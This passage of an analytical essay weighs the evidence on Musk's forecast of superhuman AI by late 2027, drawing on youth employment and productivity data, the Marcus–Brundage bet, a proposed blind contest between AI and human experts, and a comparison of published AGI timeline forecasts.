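The most worrying employment figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It compares jobs by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

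The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But the gap shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

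They also found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. This matters for Musk's forecast because the strict reading requires AI to beat the most experienced people in the field, whereas replacing a trainee requires it to be better value than the trainee.

The French figures are similar. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026 permanent hiring of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer hires a year. However, the number of young people whose permanent jobs ended also fell, by 23%, in the most exposed occupations, so hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people were leaving and creating vacancies. Banque de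 France's *Generative AI*, a summary of the same study, adds that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The news site Head Topics reported that hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that the decline in Canada had a more general cause, such as a weak economy.

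Companies' explanations for redundancies are less reliable than any of these studies. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, warns that firms sometimes blame AI for job cuts made for other reasons. A chief executive may find it easier to tell investors that the company is modernizing than that its sales are falling.

### Fees, freelance work and profits

If AI overtakes people at digital work, the price of that work should fall a long way. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have so far risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. Added features make price changes hard to interpret. If an accounting program costs 10% more but now also does a bookkeeper's work, the customer is paying much less for the same result. Statisticians try to adjust for such improvements but have no simple way to decide how much a new feature is worth.

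Freelance markets should react sooner than most, because clients buy one project at a time and can switch to AI without dismissing anyone. But official statistics don't report online freelance work separately, so most of the data on prices and volumes belong to the companies that run the marketplaces. Even with complete data, average fees could mislead, because they rise when AI takes over the cheaper projects. For example, if clients post 1,000 logo projects a month at an average of $200, and AI then takes over 600 simple ones at $100 each, the remaining 400 cost $350 on average. The average freelance fee has risen by 75%, although no designer has raised prices and designers' total income has fallen by 30%.

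Volumes are therefore more informative than average fees, and the price of an identical project is more informative than either. In late 2027, researchers could offer freelancers the same projects used to measure the automation rate and compare the bids with the original prices. A steep fall would show that freelancers faced cheap competition, but not that the competition did better work.

Company profits are a poor guide. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The figure relies on managers' impressions and counts a tiny effect the same as a large one. Competition can also keep the benefit from showing up in profits. If every law firm halves its costs and then its fees, clients gain a great deal while the firms' profits fall.

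The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effects aren't clear in the aggregate data. These mentions are weak evidence that companies are using AI well, because investors like to hear that they are.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In US business outside farming, it grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annualized rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity grew only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

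Productivity growth has nevertheless picked up recently. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, calculated that it averaged 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% during the boom of 1996 to 2004. About half of the recent growth, 1.3 percentage points, came from companies buying more equipment and using workers and machines more intensively.

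Total factor productivity is the part of growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital, and is meant to capture better technology and methods. By Li's figures, it grew by 0.7% a year, barely faster than the 0.5% from 2005 to 2022 and far slower than the 2% during the boom.

The San Francisco Fed's quarterly series gives an even lower figure. Total factor productivity grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but fell by 0.42% after adjustment for how intensively companies used people and machines. This fall doesn't mean American technology got worse. Economists estimate how hard people work from indirect signs, and any error in that estimate affects the adjusted figure. A data centre under construction also counts as investment before it has produced anything useful.

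If AI caused the faster growth, we might expect the industries that use it most to have improved most. Li found this in professional services, but finance, education and the information industry, which includes software and publishing, contributed no more to the acceleration than expected from their record before the pandemic. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) is more encouraging, reporting that output per hour in the information industry has risen unusually quickly since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The two analyses use different periods and measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Programming is where AI has improved most, which makes the St. Louis result plausible, though other changes in the industry could have contributed.

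Carollo and colleagues attribute the overall pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, also find no strong evidence of a new era, but they point out that the signals were similarly mixed early in the 1990s surge. That comparison is a reason to keep an open mind about 2030, but it offers less support for a dramatic change in the figures for 2027.

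### Figures due in early 2028

If the agencies keep to their usual timetables, these are the main US figures that will cover the end of 2027.

| Release | Period covered | Expected in 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLS jobs report | December 2027 | Early January |
| Census Bureau survey of businesses | Last weeks of 2027 | January |
| First estimate of economic output, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Late January |
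| BLS productivity and labour costs | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Early February, with a revision in March |
| San Francisco Fed's total factor productivity series | Fourth quarter of 2027 | February |
| BLS annual total factor productivity | All of 2027 | March |

The release dates could slip. The BLS first published its productivity figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 on 5 March 2026, and CME Group called it a delayed reading. The BLS published the annual figure for 2025 on 19 March, according to Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*.

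The first figures will also change. For the last quarter of 2025, BLS (2026) initially reported productivity growth of 2.8%, but Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* later gave the official figure as 1.8%. A revision that large could easily make an apparent AI boom look like an ordinary quarter, or the reverse. The annual figures for 2027 will mostly cover months before the deadline, when even Musk doesn't expect AI to have overtaken people at everything. Figures for 2028 would be a better test of AI that became superhuman in late 2027, but they won't be complete until 2029.

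### Signs that low prices couldn't explain

An employer who replaces a £40,000 copywriter with a £200 subscription may think the AI's work is worse but accept it to save money. People's choices would show that AI is better only if they chose it when it wasn't cheaper.

The clearest sign would be clients regularly paying extra for work with no human in it. Suppose a law firm offers two versions of a merger agreement with the same deadline, one written by AI alone for $60,000 and one that its partners have also revised for $50,000. If well-informed companies kept buying the first, they would have to believe that the partners' revisions made the agreement worse. Chess has already reached this point, since people who want the best move use Stockfish and don't pay a grandmaster to correct it.

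Insurers could provide similar evidence because they lose money when they misjudge risk. If an insurer charged less to cover AI's engineering calculations than a leading firm's, for the same kinds of bridge and the same payout, it would be betting that AI made fewer costly mistakes. But it would first need a record of claims, and claims over bridges can take many years to arrive.

Another sign of superhuman AI would be companies ending human review of AI's work because their own records showed that reviewers introduced more errors than they removed. Ending review only to save money wouldn't count. A fall in the pay of the most experienced programmers and lawyers would also be evidence, provided that demand for software and legal work was still growing. That would be very different from the pattern in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data, where young workers have fallen behind and experienced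 workers haven't.

One or two such cases might reflect fashion, or a client's wish to keep a secret from human staff. If they became common in many fields, with the same prices and deadlines, they would be hard to explain unless AI had overtaken the people it was replacing. Their absence would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because some customers will pay for a human author or lawyer even when they know the AI is better.

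## What test could decide the forecast, and what do other forecasters expect?

A direct test of what AI can do would be more useful than the economic figures for the end of 2027, which will arrive late and may be inconclusive. Musk hasn't proposed one, and the closest existing test is a bet that Gary Marcus, who criticised Musk's August post, made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2027.

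In December 2026, AI can probably do two of the ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage and might manage several more, though Marcus puts the number at about zero. Even a clear win for Brundage would not settle whether Musk is right, because the bet covers less work than Musk's forecast and sets a lower standard. Other forecasters' dates for superhuman AI differ by more than twenty years, only partly because they define it differently.

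### The terms of the bet

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set the stakes of their bet at ten to one. If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning (10/11) to take Brundage's side. But both men have promised to donate their own sum whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities. Marcus also asks readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

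They describe four tasks as needing an ordinary adult's ability, two as needing an expert's, and four as testing the limits of the most proficient people. The list seems to follow that order. The last column below gives a judgement based on current evidence, not a ruling under the bet.

| Task | Level | Can AI do it in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain the plot and characters without inventing anything | Ordinary adult | Little direct evidence |
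| 2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Possibly |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Probably not |
| 5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Possibly |
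| 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Not shown |
| 7. Write books of Pulitzer standard, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Exceptional | No sign of it |
| 8. Write screenplays of Oscar standard, with little or no human involvement | Exceptional | No sign of it |
| 9. Make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Exceptional | Disputable |
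| 10. Convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Exceptional | Probably |

A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage give the example of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but they may not use ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide, so the answer may not come until well into 2028.

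### Is the count really zero?

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He had earlier predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor marked this prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

His main complaint is that models still make things up, which matters for the tasks involving films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, nearly half the list. That's a reasonable complaint about a chatbot's first answer, but the bet allows far more than that. A million dollars would pay for an agent to check every citation in a brief many times over. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that AI would manage the legal task, worded identically, by the end of 2027.

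The task of converting proofs is the hardest to reconcile with a count of zero. The mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about the original wording, and he and Ernest Davis, who first framed the task, agreed on something narrower. AI would get 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and have to convert all 20, and the proofs could rely only on theorems that formal libraries already contain or that a limited amount of further reading would supply. Claude and Levent Alpöge have already written a vastly longer proof in Lean, for the Riemann hypothesis, so 20 ordinary papers look feasible. (A proof that an AI develops with Lean in mind may be easier to convert than a terse one that a person wrote for colleagues.)

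Marcus made his count before that proof, which is also relevant to the Nobel task. Nobody doubts that the result is important, but the task requires "little or no human involvement", and Alpöge chose the overall direction. The judges might also decide that mathematics isn't science.

The outcome of the coding task depends on how strictly a judge reads "bug-free". In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 had "solved" the job of rebuilding gotree, a program long enough for the bet, but even the best versions failed one test. A strict judge would have to fail them, though the same judge would fail most human programmers. Claude also had the original program to imitate, which a non-expert with an idea for an app can't provide.

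AI still doesn't learn new video games quickly. GPT-6 Astra plays some games very well, but the bet is about whether AI can pick up almost any new one. In July, Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, in which AI has to get better at a complex board game by playing it, and reported that models struggled to learn from experience. Newer models may do better.

Pulitzer-standard books and Oscar-standard screenplays look like the tasks AI is furthest from doing. Ren and Khoja gave a 70% chance that by early 2028 AI could write a film script roughly comparable to a big-budget studio's, but most big-budget films don't come close to winning an Oscar for writing. If AI fails at both books and screenplays, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight of the other tasks. If it had an independent 80% chance at each, the chance of succeeding at all eight would be only 17%, and even at 95% each it would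 be 66%.

In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, with forecasts from 54 people. Nearly all the progress relevant to these tasks has come since then, so that figure is a poor guide to the current odds.

### How Brundage could win and Musk still be wrong

Four of the tasks need only ordinary ability. If AI learned a new video game as quickly as a typical adult, that would help Brundage win the bet, but it wouldn't show the superhuman performance that Musk predicted. Brundage can also win if AI fails two of the tasks. If those two were the books and screenplays, novelists and screenwriters would still be better than AI at two well-known kinds of digital work.

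An AI could also meet Musk's standard for a task and fail Brundage's, because "bug-free" and "without hallucinating any cases" are absolute standards. For example, it could write better code than any living programmer and still leave an occasional bug. But an AI that was superhuman at everything digital would almost certainly pass at least eight of the ten tasks.

Marcus twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, and Musk never answered. If Musk had accepted the second offer, they would have had to agree on judges and on what counts as a win, and the August forecast would now have a proper test.

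### A proposed test

No one has agreed to the test proposed here. The organizers would publish a list of 40 fields by the end of March 2027, so that neither side could add or drop fields once the results were known. Thirty might be kinds of paid work, from tax accounting to animation. The other ten would be things people mostly do for their own sake, such as translating poetry or playing strategy games. Anyone could nominate a field before the list closed.

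Each field would have two sets of tasks. The organizers would draw 30 at random from work that people had recently commissioned or published. They would also buy five more from specialists who want AI to fail, with a bonus for each task on which people beat it. The random tasks represent typical work, which matters for the professional reading. The specialists' tasks suit the strict reading because they are the most likely to reveal an exception to "anything". A specialist might write an unfair task, such as guessing what someone told him in an unrecorded private conversation. Two outsiders would therefore have to confirm that each task was digital, that somebody would care about the result and that good judges could recognize a good answer.

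Qualified professionals would do the random tasks. For the hostile tasks, the organizers would hire the best person or team they could find, at perhaps $5,000 a day per person. The AI could cost up to five times as much as the humans but could take no longer than they did. The humans could not use AI, and the AI would get no human help. Three experts would then compare the results without knowing which came from the AI.

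One defeat on a hostile task shouldn't refute the strict reading, because even a clearly better AI will sometimes lose. After each defeat, the specialists would write ten more tasks of the same kind, and the defeat would stand only if people won at least nine of them. If AI had a 60% chance of winning every comparison, it would lose about 80 of the 200 hostile tasks, but the chance of any of those defeats standing would be only about one in eight, and the chance of two standing would be less than 1%. Two standing defeats would therefore be good evidence against Musk's forecast. The rule favors his forecast, since it would usually miss a kind of task on which people won 70% of the time.

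| Reading | What the organizers would use | AI passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | The 200 hostile tasks, against the best people and teams | It wins at least 115 and has no more than one standing defeat |
| Professional | The 1,200 random tasks, against qualified professionals | It wins at least 21 of 30 in at least 36 of the 40 fields |
| Loose | The leading existing test in each main field, with experts' scores | It outscores the experts in every field that has such a test |

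To show that its system was finished by the deadline, each company would register a digital fingerprint of any system it wanted to enter by 31 December 2027. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the system's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. The organizers would run the contest in early 2028, after checking that each system still matched its fingerprint. Unreleased models could enter on the same terms. A model that a company refused to enter would not count, however good the company said it was.

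Companies could spend up to ten person-weeks preparing a system for each field, as in the bet, but they would have to finish before anyone saw the tasks. The organizers would also choose one system per field in advance, because entering systems from five companies would give AI five chances at every task.

In this contest the AI would attempt every task, so the judges wouldn't have to guess whether it could do something nobody has tried, as Marcus and Brundage's judges may have to. Work outside the 40 fields would count for neither side. The test could therefore refute the strict reading but not prove it, since no list can cover "anything".

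If tasks took two days on average and AI won 60% of the hostile ones, paying the human side would cost roughly $32 million, mostly for the repeats. That is a lot for a research group, but it's about 0.05% of what SpaceX paid for Cursor.

Metaculus already runs a contest of this sort in forecasting. Its best human forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions about future events, so nobody can look up the answers, and their forecasts are scored against what happens. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a collection of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that the humans won all four quarterly tournaments by a large margin and were still ahead of every individual bot in May 2026. That lead may not have lasted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would catch up in about six months, and a few of the top human forecasters were no longer confident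 of beating them.

### Seven forecasts and what they define

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts faster than most forecasters. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2028, and Eli Lifland by mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

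The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Its main figures were a doubled pace of progress, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From these, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, or roughly 2^0.8. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance of occurring by November.

Lifland and colleagues were right to take such a large surprise seriously, but METR's estimate is rough. Over the range of speed-ups that wouldn't have surprised METR, the same calculation puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4. Other methods they tried put the Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while Musk made no exception for one.

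Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they have moved in the right direction but a little too far. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. An article with the same title on the news site Nextgov/FCW reported a new date from Sentinel, a forecasting group that had previously expected superhuman AI in 2031.

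The slowest forecasts here come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panels in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The forecast by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, falls somewhere in between.

| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
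| --- | --- | --- |
| Ren and Khoja, December 2025 | Join a company as a remote worker and complete big projects alone for weeks | 65% by the end of 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
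| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Be superhuman | About 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

The range from Lifland and colleagues is the most useful for judging Musk's forecast because their definition is the closest to his. Their milestone is easier to meet, so anyone who accepts their view of progress should consider Musk's literal claim less likely than that milestone, to which they give a probability of at most 65%.

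Company leaders tend to be vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). That would be after Musk's deadline. Sam Altman of OpenAI told an interviewer around the start of September that he now thought a short path to superintelligence "may happen", a remark Marcus quotes with some scorn. Altman's remark doesn't include a date to check.

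### Definitions or pace?

Ren and Khoja's list gives some idea of how much definitions matter, because the same two people made all the forecasts at once, with the same view of progress. For the end of 2027, they gave 85% to AI legal briefs without invented cases and 65% to AI remote workers. For the end of 2028, they gave only 40% to AI that outperforms most mathematicians in every area of mathematics. That forecast allows an extra year, but AI could fail the test by falling short in a single obscure area.

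Another difference is between what AI can do and what it does. Some of Alexander's readers replied that if he believed his 25% forecast, he should bet on office employment collapsing by the end of 2027. But he had separately given only a 25% chance that AI would be doing even half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

Wording can affect forecasts even when people think they are answering the same question. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), an essay on a personal website, reports that experts' median date moves by more than seventy years when a survey asks about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks. Some occupations are physical, which would explain part of the shift but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

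We can see the effect of beliefs about pace only by comparing people who answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the institute, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts all answered the same questions, so different definitions can't be the main cause of their disagreement.

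How much the definition matters also depends on how fast AI improves. Someone who expects progress as fast as Lifland and colleagues do will expect AI to go from beating a 90th-percentile lawyer to beating the best one within months, while someone who expects slow progress may think that will take decades. The gap of more than twenty years between their forecast and those of the institute's panels therefore comes mostly from different expectations about pace, though the panels also answered months before METR's report. Definitions matter more with only thirteen months left before Musk's deadline, because AI could easily be able to do "most tasks" before it and "anything" only after it.

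Forecasters who expected slower progress have done badly lately. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and it happened in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it by less. He says he underestimated it too. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

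This seems to contradict Taylor, who found that most of the predictions she checked for 2025 were too optimistic. But she collected striking claims that individuals chose to make, while many of Todd's examples come from panels that had to answer the organizers' questions. Todd's evidence is also mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. He thinks most forecasters were right to expect little change in jobs and economic growth by now.

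In Todd's comparison, company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to eighteen. Applying the same ratio to Musk's sixteen months gives a date between the end of 2027 and August 2030.
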